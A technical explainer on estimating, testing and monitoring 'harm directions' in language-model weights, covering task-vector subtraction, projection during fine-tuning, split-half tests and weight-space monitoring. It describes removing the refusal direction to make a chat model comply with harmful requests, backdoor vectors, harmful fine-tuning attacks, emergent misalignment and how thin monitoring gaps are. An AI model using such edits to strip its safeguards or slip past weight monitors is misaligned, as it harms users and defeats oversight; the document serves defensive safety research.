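# Harm directions in model weights: estimating them, testing them, and checking them as training continues

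## What a harm direction is and what it is used for

A large language model generates text using many numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A harm direction is a way of changing many weights together, in fixed proportions, that makes the model more capable of producing harmful output or more likely to produce it. If one pattern of weight change is responsible for the harm, a developer could reverse that pattern, keep training from producing it, or watch for it.

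The word "direction" comes from treating a model's weights as coordinates. A vector θ with one entry for each trainable parameter represents the model as a point in weight space, which has as many dimensions as there are trainable parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, moves this point from θ₀ to θ₁. Dividing the change θ₁ − θ₀ by its length gives a unit vector (a vector of length 1), which keeps the direction of the change but not its size.

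*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) called the full difference between the fine-tuned and original weights a task vector, τ, and showed that simple arithmetic on it changes behaviour in predictable ways. A developer computes θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ sets how far the weights move. Starting from the original model, λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction.

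### Cosines and projections

In a toy model with three weights, the harm direction might be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and a new round of training might change the weights by u = (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the dot product, 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The length of u is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 2/(1 × 3), or about 0.67. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

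The projection of u onto d is the part of the update that lies along d, which is 2 × d = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting that part, or "projecting it out", leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose dot product with d is zero. The original update would have raised the second weight by 1, but the projected update lowers it by 0.6. Projecting out a direction stops movement along that direction, but it doesn't preserve the update's changes to individual weights.

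Real cosines are much smaller than 0.67 and hard to interpret on their own. The cosine that a harmless run reaches is a much better baseline than zero, because two fine-tuning runs are never random relative to each other. They usually share a starting model, a language and an answer format. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, or 0.00003 for a billion weights, so a cosine of 0.1 could be far above chance because of these shared features alone.

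### Weight directions, activation directions and edits

Much of the research cited about harm directions studies directions in a model's activations rather than its weights. As a model processes text, it computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. These vectors are its activations, and the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models used in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026), that vector has 3,584 entries, while the model has roughly seven billion weights. An activation direction r is a unit vector in the space of residual-stream vectors. The best known is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used to switch refusals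 on and off. The cosine between r and a direction over all weights is undefined, because the two have different numbers of entries.

The confusion arises because r can be used to edit weights. Let W be a matrix that writes h = Wz into the residual stream, where z is an upstream vector. Removing r from h gives h − r(rᵀh), which equals (I − rrᵀ)Wz, where I is the identity matrix. So a developer can store W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W once, and the edited matrix can no longer write along r. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They add that the other common intervention, adding a fixed vector to the activations, cannot be built into W in the same way, because a fixed vector does not scale with z.

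Arditi and colleagues used the edit to disable refusal. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) applies the same idea defensively. It finds a small set of toxic activation directions and projects them out of weight matrices in the model's feed-forward layers.

The edit moves the model in weight space by changing each matrix W by −rrᵀW. Because this change depends on W, the same r produces different changes in two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training). A successful edit is evidence about r, but it doesn't show whether training on harmful data would have moved the weights along the same line.

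### The part that reads and the part that writes

The change −r(rᵀW) is a rank-one update baᵀ, the simplest kind of weight update. Applied to an input x, it gives (baᵀ)x = b(aᵀx), which is the vector b scaled by the number aᵀx. The vector a is called the read part because it determines how strongly the update responds to x, and b is called the write part because it sets the direction of the change in the output. With a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 2, 0) and x = (3, 5, 1), the number aᵀx is 3 and the layer's output changes by (0, 6, 0). If the first entry of x were zero, the update would have no effect. In the edit above, the write part is −r and the read part is Wᵀr.

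LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. This product is a sum of rank-one updates, each made from a column of B and the matching row of A. Masiak and colleagues treat each row of A as a condition and each column of B as the vector to add when the condition holds. In ordinary LoRA this interpretation is unreliable when the rank exceeds one, because BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M, so many different sets of conditions and vectors give exactly the same update. At rank one, M is a non-zero number, so the update determines the condition and the vector up to scale and sign.

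Some evidence suggests that trained adapters write along one line. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compares the vectors that a LoRA layer adds at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the pairwise cosines were close to 1 in absolute value, so the line hardly varied, though the vectors' sign and size could.

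The cosine between two rank-one weight updates is the cosine of their write parts times the cosine of their read parts, which matters when comparing activation space with weight space. Two updates can write the same vector and still be perpendicular in weight space if they respond to perpendicular input features. A study of activations would then correctly find one shared direction, and a study of weights would correctly find two unrelated ones.

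*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) shows how closely changes to weights correspond to changes to activations in a standard feed-forward layer. For small changes, altering the weights has nearly the same effect as altering the layer's input, except that updating the layer's last matrix adds a term that altering the input does not produce. The effect of a fixed weight update on activations also varies with the input. A result about activations may therefore hold for weights too, but it needs to be tested on the weights separately.

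### Four things that "harm" may mean

Papers on harm directions measure at least four different properties under the one word:

- hazardous knowledge or skill, such as being able to give a working synthesis route for a toxin;
- willingness to comply with a harmful request;
- recognition, meaning internal vectors that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones;
- a broadly misaligned disposition, which shows up as harmful behaviour on topics far from anything in the fine-tuning data.

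Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give good reason to distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its willingness to comply. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it. At the first position, activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, and at the second they grouped by whether the model refused. Subtracting group means gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity averaged around 0.1 on Llama2.

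One test appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This suggests that the two directions are different, since a single direction should have had the same effect both times.

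Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction barely changed. This suggests that a weight difference from this kind of training captures the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests but very little of its recognition that they are harmful, at least when the training is this narrow.

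*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but the separation can depend on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge only in the late layers. This finding is about activations and doesn't show whether harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in the weights.

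Skill is harder to measure because the usual test, a compliance test, measures only the share of harmful requests a model answers (the attack success rate). A model can refuse every request and still have the knowledge to answer. When Arditi and colleagues gave 159 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, it complied with 7.0% of them before the refusal edit and 79.2% after. The edit uses no examples of harmful answers, so the model's answers came from what it had already learned.

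A model can also comply with a request without giving a useful answer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions and found that it answered safety questions with single characters. Llama Guard, a widely used model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers unsafe. Even for models whose answers stayed coherent, one judge's compliance rates did not match another's harmfulness rates. To measure skill, an evaluator needs to score answers for correctness, using questions that have checkable answers and that the model does not refuse.

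### Subtracting, projecting out and monitoring

Subtraction is the oldest of the three uses. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic generations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the drop in toxicity depended on the vector's direction. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes the same subtraction for a chat model, using 40,000 harmful examples to build the harmful model.

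*ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) calls such a difference a "harm direction" and keeps only its largest entries before subtracting it. On the paper's own benchmark of sensitive requests, models were scored for qualities such as empathy and truthfulness. Compared with the unedited model with the desired qualities written into its prompt, the subtracted model scored lower for Llama (0.658 against 0.693) but higher for Mistral (0.647 against 0.625).

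This use needs the most accurate estimate. The direction, its sign and the distance all have to be right, and anything else mixed into the vector, such as answer style or general fluency, is subtracted along with the harm.

Projecting out is applied during training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a version that computes two gradients at every step, one for the user's task and one for a single safety example. If their dot product is negative, the task update would make the model less safe, so the method removes the conflicting part. The direction doesn't need to stay accurate over a long distance in weight space, but it must be right for the current weights, so the method recomputes it at every step.

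*AsFT* (2025) instead penalises updates that depart from a direction associated with safety training, on the grounds that a purely harmful direction is hard to identify when harmful data and model architectures vary so much. The weakness is that much ordinary, useful learning presumably departs from that direction too.

In monitoring, a developer compares each new weight update with a known harmful one, without changing the model. This requires a reliable gap between harmful and benign runs, and so far the gaps are small. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports such a comparison for SafeOff, a form of benign fine-tuning that makes a model less safe, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SafeOff's cosines with two harmful reference runs were 0.13 and 0.23, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for a matched benign run. The second gap, 0.03, is a weak basis for an alarm. The comparison also used only the 5% of coordinates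 in certain matrices where the SafeOff and benign updates differed most, because parts shared with benign training can hide the difference when whole updates are compared. A developer monitoring a real training run would not have both updates from which to choose those coordinates.

### What an estimate has to pass

All three uses fail if the estimated direction is an accident of the data, so the first test is to estimate it again with other prompts, another dataset or another random seed and check that the result is nearly the same. A direction that tracks blunt phrasing or long answers could also pass this test. The second test therefore checks whether the direction is specific to harm, and to the kind of harm the developer cares about. This test uses benign fine-tuning as the comparison because it is a stricter control than a random vector.

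The third test is whether the direction still holds after more training. The effect of a refusal edit, for example, can fade. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data containing roughly 0.1% refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 0.61. Across all their runs, further training reversed only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights on average, so a developer who inspected only the edited weights would have concluded that the edit was still working.

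## Estimating the direction from harmful training

Developers usually estimate a harm direction by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples and recording how the weights change. The copy also learns the examples' length, layout, topic and tone. The estimators below differ mainly in how much of the weight change from these other features they leave in.

### The task vector

The simplest estimator is the task vector of Ilharco and colleagues, computed on harmful data:

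τ = θ_harm − θ₀

Here θ_harm is the model after harmful fine-tuning. The cost is one fine-tuning run and the storage for a second copy of the weights.

Writing out the training run shows what τ contains. In plain gradient descent, step t changes the weights by −ηg_t, where η is the learning rate and g_t is the gradient of the loss on that step's batch. Over T steps,

τ = −η(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{T−1})

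The loss counts every token of the harmful answers, so a token that starts a numbered list contributes to g_t in the same way as a token that names a poison. τ therefore includes whatever made the harmful text easier to predict. Many runs use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight and can also shrink all the weights slightly. τ includes that shrinkage too, although it is unrelated to harm.

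### Toxicity and the random-vector control

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and two smaller GPT-2 models for five epochs on comments from the Civil Comments dataset with a toxicity score above 0.8. After this training, 57% of the Large model's outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the scaled harm direction, λτ, from the original model's weights, sampled 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial", and counted how many an automatic classifier marked as toxic. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check the model's general ability.

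The control replaced τ with a vector of random numbers, one for each weight, rescaled so that each layer's part had the same length as the corresponding part of τ. The rest of the procedure was the same.

| Model | Toxic, untouched | Toxic, random vector | Toxic, τ subtracted | Perplexity, untouched | Perplexity, τ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 25.2 | 25.3 |
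| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 16.4 | 16.9 |

The untouched GPT-2 Medium produced toxic text 4.3% of the time. The real vector reduced that to 1.8%, while a random vector of the same size reduced it only to 4.2%. This suggests that the real vector didn't lower toxicity simply because any change of that size makes the model worse at writing. Damaging a model can also make it less toxic. Training GPT-2 to do badly on toxic comments, a method known as gradient ascent, cut toxic outputs to 0% but raised perplexity above ten billion, which means the model had stopped predicting language at all.

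The evidence is thin for GPT-2 Small, where the random-vector control alone accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.2-point drop. The remaining gap, 3.2% against 2.5%, is about the size of the sampling error for such a comparison. The gap is roughly three times the sampling error in the Medium model and wider still in the Large model.

The researchers tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the untouched model. This rule guaranteed that the perplexity columns would hardly rise, so the finding is how far toxicity fell within that limit.

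A random vector is still a lenient control, since it only rules out the size of the weight change as the explanation. Subtracting a task vector from fine-tuning on any internet comments might have had the same effect as subtracting the toxic one. However, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on non-toxic comments from the same dataset also cut toxic outputs, to 1.8%. That run moved the weights towards comment style, while subtracting τ moves them away from it, so the loss of comment style probably doesn't explain the drop in toxicity. Subtracting a task vector obtained by fine-tuning on non-toxic comments would test this more directly.

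Subtracting τ also does not necessarily have the opposite effect to training. Toxic fine-tuning damaged GPT-2 Small's general fluency somewhat, raising its perplexity from 25.2 to 28.1, but subtracting τ did not lower perplexity below 25.2. A vector can accurately record how training changed the weights and still poorly predict the effect of changing them in the opposite direction.

### Keeping only the largest entries

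GPT-2 had no refusals to lose, so the toxicity result doesn't bear on whether a chat model complies with harmful requests. Banerjee and colleagues applied the same subtraction to chat models in 2025, after fine-tuning each one on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. They first trimmed the task vector, here called H, to the m entries with the largest absolute values:

H′ᵢ = Hᵢ if |Hᵢ| is among the m largest, and 0 otherwise

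Trimming the task vector to its largest changes takes almost no extra computation and leaves every other weight alone. It is based on the assumption that the largest changes matter most, but a change's size doesn't show what the change was for. If the harmful answers all share an unusual format, the weights that encode the format may well have changed most, and trimming would then keep the format and discard some of the harm.

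On Mistral-7B, the edit reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, from 0.50 to 0.39. The rate fell from 0.28 to 0.15 on another benchmark, HarmEval, but only from 0.19 to 0.17 on the researchers' own benchmark. The full ProSocialAlign system, which adds a second model to steer each token the first one writes, lowered the rate on HEx-PHI to 0.31.

These figures measure how willing the model is to comply after its weights are edited. They are decent evidence that the subtraction has an effect, but weaker evidence about the direction itself. The baseline again had the desired qualities written into its prompt, so 0.50 isn't the plain model's rate. The attack-success comparison also doesn't include a random vector with the same length and number of non-zero entries, so part of the 11-point drop could come from disturbing the weights in general. The subtraction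 probably didn't do heavy damage, since the full system scored 62.56% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 62.58% for the prompted baseline.

Subtracting the direction from Llama-3-8B reveals little about the direction, because the model had almost no harmful behaviour to remove. With the prompt alone, it complied with 2.3% of HEx-PHI requests, and the edit lowered that to 0.9%. On the other four benchmarks, the rate started at 0.4% or lower and rose slightly after the edit. Adding the direction and checking whether harmful behaviour appears would be more informative.

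### Subtracting a matched clean run

A more direct way to get rid of format and topic is to train twice. One copy of the model gets harmful data, the other gets clean data that matches it in everything else, and the estimate is the difference between the two:

δ = θ_harm − θ_clean

The starting model cancels out, and so does any movement that both runs share.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, used this design to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They fine-tuned two copies of CLIP, an image model, on the same classification task. They trained one copy normally and trained the other to also output a class of the attacker's choosing whenever a patch covering 1% of the pixels appeared in the image. The backdoor vector is the difference between the two copies' weights.

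Adding more of this vector to the clean model sharply raised the share of patched images assigned to the attacker's class, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. A good paired difference should have this effect because it contains the planted behaviour and little of the ordinary task. But the harm here is a planted misclassification in an image model, so the result supports the pairing method more than it supports any claim about language models.

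Pairing requires a second training run and writing a matched clean dataset. It also adds noise, because two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights if the examples are in a different order. If each run contributes an independent random error of length e, the difference contains an error of about √2 × e. Removing the shared part also usually makes δ shorter than τ, so noise is a larger fraction of δ. Using the same seed and example order for both runs should reduce the noise a little.

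Pawlak and colleagues also tried a filter that could reduce this noise. They subtracted each of several clean models from one backdoored model, added up the differences, and kept only the entries whose sign was the same in every difference. This produced the strongest backdoor in seven of eight comparisons and worked better than a random mask that kept the same number of entries. They wanted a backdoor that survives merging with other models, but the filter seems better suited to harm directions than trimming by size, because it discards entries whose sign depends on which clean model was subtracted. It does not remove chance effects of the harmful run, because all the differences share them.

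Choosing the data for the clean run is difficult. If the harmful run teaches a model to answer dangerous requests, the clean run could pair the same requests with refusals. The topic then cancels, but δ also contains refusal training in reverse, so subtracting δ adds refusal training to the model. Attack success could fall even if the harmful run had contributed nothing useful. Alternatively, the clean run could pair harmless requests with helpful answers. The answer format then cancels, but δ still contains the dangerous subject matter. A developer can reasonably choose either design, but the two resulting vectors estimate different quantities.

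### An example with four weights

A toy model has four weights, θ₀ = (4, 2, 1, 5). The first controls answer format, the second topic, and the third harmful compliance, while the fourth affects none of them. No real model is laid out this neatly, but the arithmetic is the same. Harmful fine-tuning gives θ_harm = (7, 3, 3, 5), and a clean run with the same format and topics gives θ_clean = (7, 3, 1, 6).

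- The task vector is τ = θ_harm − θ₀ = (3, 1, 2, 0).
- The clean run's own task vector is θ_clean − θ₀ = (3, 1, 0, 1).
- The paired difference is δ = θ_harm − θ_clean = (0, 0, 2, −1).

τ and the clean run's vector have the same first two entries. These entries make up 10/14, or about 71%, of τ's squared length, and any fine-tune on that format and topic would cause the same movement. The cosine between τ and the clean run's vector is 10/(√14 × √11), or 0.81, so a developer who monitored training with τ as a harm direction would raise the alarm over a harmless run. The cosine between δ and the clean run's vector is only −0.13.

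In this toy model the true harm direction is (0, 0, 1, 0). Its cosine with τ is 0.53, and its cosine with the paired difference δ is 0.89. The cosine with δ is below 1 because the last entry of δ is −1, which arose by chance from the clean run.

Subtracting τ from θ₀ gives (1, 1, −1, 5), and subtracting δ gives (4, 2, −1, 6). Both edits lower the harmful weight by 2. Subtracting τ also lowers the format weight by 3 and the topic weight by 1, so it removes abilities the model had before the harmful training.

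Trimming each vector to its largest entry makes the contrast sharper. τ becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), which contains only format and no harm, while δ becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), which is exactly the harm component. At least in this example, trimming is useful when combined with pairing but works badly as a replacement for it.

### One gradient step

The cheapest estimator skips the training run. It takes one batch of harmful examples, computes the gradient g_h of the loss at the current weights, and uses

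d = −g_h/‖g_h‖

where ‖g_h‖ is the gradient's length. The minus sign is easy to lose. The gradient points towards higher loss on the harmful answers, which makes those answers less likely, so the harm direction is the opposite one. In plain gradient descent, d is the direction of the very first step of a harmful fine-tune.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, called a step along this direction a harmful perturbation and built a defence around it. They had in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and can't be sure what is in the customers' data. During its own safety training, before any customer data arrives, the company simulates a harmful step and penalises the progress that the step makes. The method minimises

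f(w) + μ[h(w) − h(w − αg_h/‖g_h‖)]

where w is the current weights, f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, α is the length of the simulated step and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket is the amount by which one harmful step would reduce the harmful loss. For a small α it is roughly α‖g_h‖, so the penalty moves the model towards weights where the harmful gradient is short and harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. Booster never subtracts a stored direction. It uses each estimate for a single update and then computes a new one.

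Each update takes three forward and backward passes instead of one, and safety training of Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on data that was 10% harmful, an automatic classifier marked 8.3% of its answers to harmful prompts as harmful, compared with 33.7% for a model that had ordinary safety training.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Booster's penalty with an older defence that perturbs activations during safety training. Its weight-space term, which Booster also uses in practice, is g_h − g̃_h, where g̃_h is the harmful gradient after the simulated step. This difference measures curvature and is not another estimate of the harm direction. To first order it equals αKg_h/‖g_h‖, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss, and multiplying by K generally changes the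 vector's direction.

The combined method takes about four passes per update. It produced the least flagged content of the defences compared, while a variant with only the weight-space penalty refused most often, on five of the ten prompts (50%). The evaluation ran each configuration only once. Akram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the trade-off as a pattern they observed, which seems right.

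A single gradient reflects the format and topic of the training data, as a task vector does, and possibly more strongly, since a model often picks up the layout of new data early in a fine-tune. It is also noisy because it comes from one batch, which is ten examples in Booster. The noise should largely average out over thousands of updates with fresh batches, but not for a developer who stores one gradient to subtract later. Subtracting the gradient on a matched clean batch from the harmful one would bring the benefit of pairing and require only one extra pass.

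### Choices that change the estimate

The first choice is which harmful data to use. Huang and colleagues varied how many harmful examples Booster could draw on. With 5, 10 or 20 examples, the model still gave harmful answers 54% to 66% of the time after the later attack. With 50 examples the figure dropped to 5.1%, and with 5,000 it was 4.0%. The attack data and the test prompts came from the same collection as the examples, which is much easier than covering harm in general. Similarity also mattered in the backdoor experiments of Pawlak and colleagues. A vector from one attack strengthened another attack considerably when only the random seed or the position of the patch differed, and less when the target class or the task differed.

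The starting model also affects the estimate. In image models, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a task vector removed less of an ability when fine-tuning had added less of it. They suspect that a small gain gives no clear direction to reverse. If so, fine-tuning a chat model that already answers most harmful requests would yield a poor vector, even though subtracting a good one would help most in such a model.

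They also tested learning rate and training length, again on image models. As the learning rate rose, performance fell more steeply for models built by adding task vectors than for the fine-tuned models themselves. A model can therefore learn the harmful behavior well and still yield a bad vector. Training length mattered less. The direction settled early, and vectors from a few hundred steps worked about as well as vectors from the full 2,000. This may not carry over to harmful text, but it is easy to check by saving copies of the weights during training.

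Low-rank fine-tuning restricts the estimate, because LoRA can only produce updates of limited rank (Booster used 32), and only in the matrices that have adapters. At the start of training, B is normally zero and A is random. If G is the gradient for the full matrix W, one step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG, while one step of LoRA changes it by −ηGAᵀA, ignoring LoRA's scaling constant. The factor AᵀA removes every part of the gradient whose read vector is perpendicular to the rows of A. Because those rows are random, a one-step estimate from the start of training depends on the seed as well as the data.

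With LoRA, the paired difference is B_harm A_harm − B_clean A_clean. Subtracting the thin matrices before multiplying them gives a different, meaningless result, because the same weight update can be split into thin matrices in many ways.

The last choice is the scaling coefficient, which doesn't change the direction but affects whether an edit built on it works. When Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors together, the best coefficient varied so much between combinations that they recommended tuning it each time. Booster is also sensitive to α, the length of its simulated step. The harmful score after the attack was 4.7% with α at 0.01 and 72.4% with α at 0.5, which is worse than the 31.8% with no simulated step. A gradient approximates the loss only near the current weights, and a step of 0.5 was evidently too long for that approximation to hold.

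Gradient ascent ruined the models when Ilharco and colleagues applied it in full. But in their image models, moving only part of the way towards the ascent-trained weights removed the target ability with less damage to other abilities than subtracting the task vector caused. A fair comparison of two candidate directions therefore requires tuning each one's coefficient separately.

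## Testing whether the estimate repeats across prompts and datasets

If two models fine-tuned on harmful data learned the same thing, their harm directions should have a high cosine similarity. What counts as high depends on the baseline, which differs greatly between weight space and activation space.

### The chance baseline

The cosine between a unit vector and a random unit vector with D entries is typically about 1/√D in size. We can rotate the axes so that the first vector becomes (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the cosine equal to the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's D entries add up to 1, and no entry is favoured, so each square averages 1/D. The typical cosine is about 0.000012 for 7 billion weights and 0.014 for a residual stream with 5,120 entries.

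A cosine of 0.05 is thus about 4,000 times the chance level for two weight vectors, but less than four times the level for two activation vectors of that size. The overlap is small in both cases, since only 0.25% (0.05²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, computed the weight direction that most quickly makes misaligned answers more likely than aligned ones in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with that direction, more than 6,000 times the 0.0000029 for a random vector. But the cosine was 0.0233 for a step on harmless chat and 0.0316 for a step on the same insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed, so almost any real text would apparently have beaten a random vector.

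The estimation procedure can raise the baseline too. Nadaf also compared activation shifts in three misaligned models, after removing one shared direction from all of them, and found an agreement of 0.90. Random adapters put through the same procedure agreed at 0.11, well above the 0.014 expected by chance, because removing a shared direction leaves correlated remainders. The misaligned models' agreement is far above both baselines, but a result of 0.10 would have exceeded chance without exceeding what random adapters produce. Running random or harmless inputs through the whole pipeline is therefore worthwhile before trusting a modest cosine.

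### The split-half test

The standard test of repeatability is to split the harmful examples into two random halves, estimate a direction from each half and take the cosine. Let the unit vector s be whatever the two halves have in common, and suppose that each estimate has cosine c with it:

d₁ = cs + √(1 − c²) e₁

d₂ = cs + √(1 − c²) e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors perpendicular to s, and they hold each half's own error. Multiplying out gives

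d₁ · d₂ = c² + (1 − c²)(e₁ · e₂)

If the errors are independent, e₁ · e₂ is close to zero in a space with this many dimensions, and the cosine between the two estimates is about c², where c is the cosine of each estimate with s. A cosine of 0.64 between the two estimates therefore implies that each has a cosine of 0.8 with s, and a cosine of 0.25 implies 0.5.

The average of the two estimates aligns better with s than either estimate does alone. Its cosine with s is c√2/√(1 + c²), which is 0.88 when c is 0.8. Averaging five such estimates would give 0.95.

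Estimates from two datasets of different quality have different cosines, c₁ and c₂, with their common component, and the cosine between the two estimates is c₁c₂. You can't tell from this product alone which estimate is worse. With a third estimate, you can calculate c₁ from c₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, where rᵢⱼ is the cosine between estimates i and j, and you can find c₂ and c₃ the same way. If r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, then c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

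The best numbers on how many examples a stable estimate needs come from work on steering vectors, which are directions that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from random subsets of the example pairs, and compared each one with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity between the two passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

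These figures are somewhat higher than a split-half test would give, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector. If the errors are independent, 0.95 in this design corresponds to about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs. A weight direction may need many more examples, or fewer. The same procedure would show which, but it would require one fine-tuning run per subset.

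### Why LoRA runs can disagree in the weights

With LoRA, two runs can fail the split-half test even though the resulting models behave almost identically. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) compared 18 pairs of fine-tuning runs on image-text models, where the runs in each pair differed only in seed. The weight updates had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, but the changes in how strongly the models matched images with prompts had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97.

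*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which also doesn't study harm, reports an even wider gap. Across 15 seeds, the updates had a cosine similarity of 0.026, while the changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

The cause is LoRA's random starting matrix A, which changes little during training, so each seed confines the update to a different random subspace. In the one-step case from the previous section, where the update is −ηGAᵀA, the updates from two runs with the same gradient G have an expected cosine of only about r/k, where r is the rank and k is the number of inputs to the weight matrix. With a rank of 32 and 3,584 inputs, that is 0.009.

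*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* recommends comparing adapters by their activations instead. This is a sensible way to check whether two runs taught the model the same thing, but a developer who wants to subtract a weight vector needs to know whether the vector itself repeats. Starting every run from the same A and varying only the data and its order would remove most of the problem, as would full fine-tuning.

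### What both halves have in common

A high split-half cosine shows that s repeats, but not what s represents. Anything both halves share ends up in s, including the prompt format, the tone and the average length of the answers.

In the earlier four-weight example, the task vector was (3, 1, 2, 0), and only the third entry related to harm. A second run on similar examples would give nearly the same vector, so the split-half cosine would be close to 1, even though the vector's cosine with the true harm direction is only 0.53.

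The same thing happens in real models. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) estimated steering vectors with seven prompt types, which differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, opened with an instruction, or included five worked examples. When they resampled within one prompt type, using 200 to 500 examples, the cosine similarities between vectors were above 0.99. When they kept the same examples and changed the prompt type, the similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

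All seven types moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. So two vectors can both be useful even if the cosine between them is low. But steering wasn't very reliable with any of them, and it pushed the answer the wrong way on roughly a third of the test samples.

A small extension of the formula uses such a comparison. Suppose s is a mixture of the harm direction, with which it has cosine α, and a component due to format. Two estimates in the same format have a cosine of c². Two estimates in unrelated formats share only the harm part, so their cosine is c²α². Dividing the second cosine by the first gives α². If the cosine is 0.96 within a format and 0.35 across formats, α is about 0.6. This is an upper limit, because two formats usually have something in common (both may be in polite English, for instance), and the calculation includes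 that in the harm part.

Shared training history can also make directions in weight space look more similar than they are. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained in sequence on mathematics, search and two other kinds of task. The task vectors for search and the two later stages had cosines of about 0.57, but each later vector included all the earlier training. Comparing only the changes made during each stage gave cosines no larger than 0.004. Harm directions taken from two points in a single training run need the same correction.

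Repeatability is also a bad way to choose between candidate directions. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf extracted one small set of activation directions for the contrast between a reckless and a cautious speaker and another for a contrast in writing style. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recklessness directions overlapped at 0.51 between subject areas and the style directions at 0.80, so a developer who kept the most repeatable directions would have kept the ones for style.

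### The case for a convergent direction

The best-known claim that a harm direction repeats across datasets comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from one narrow area starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Other researchers then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice.

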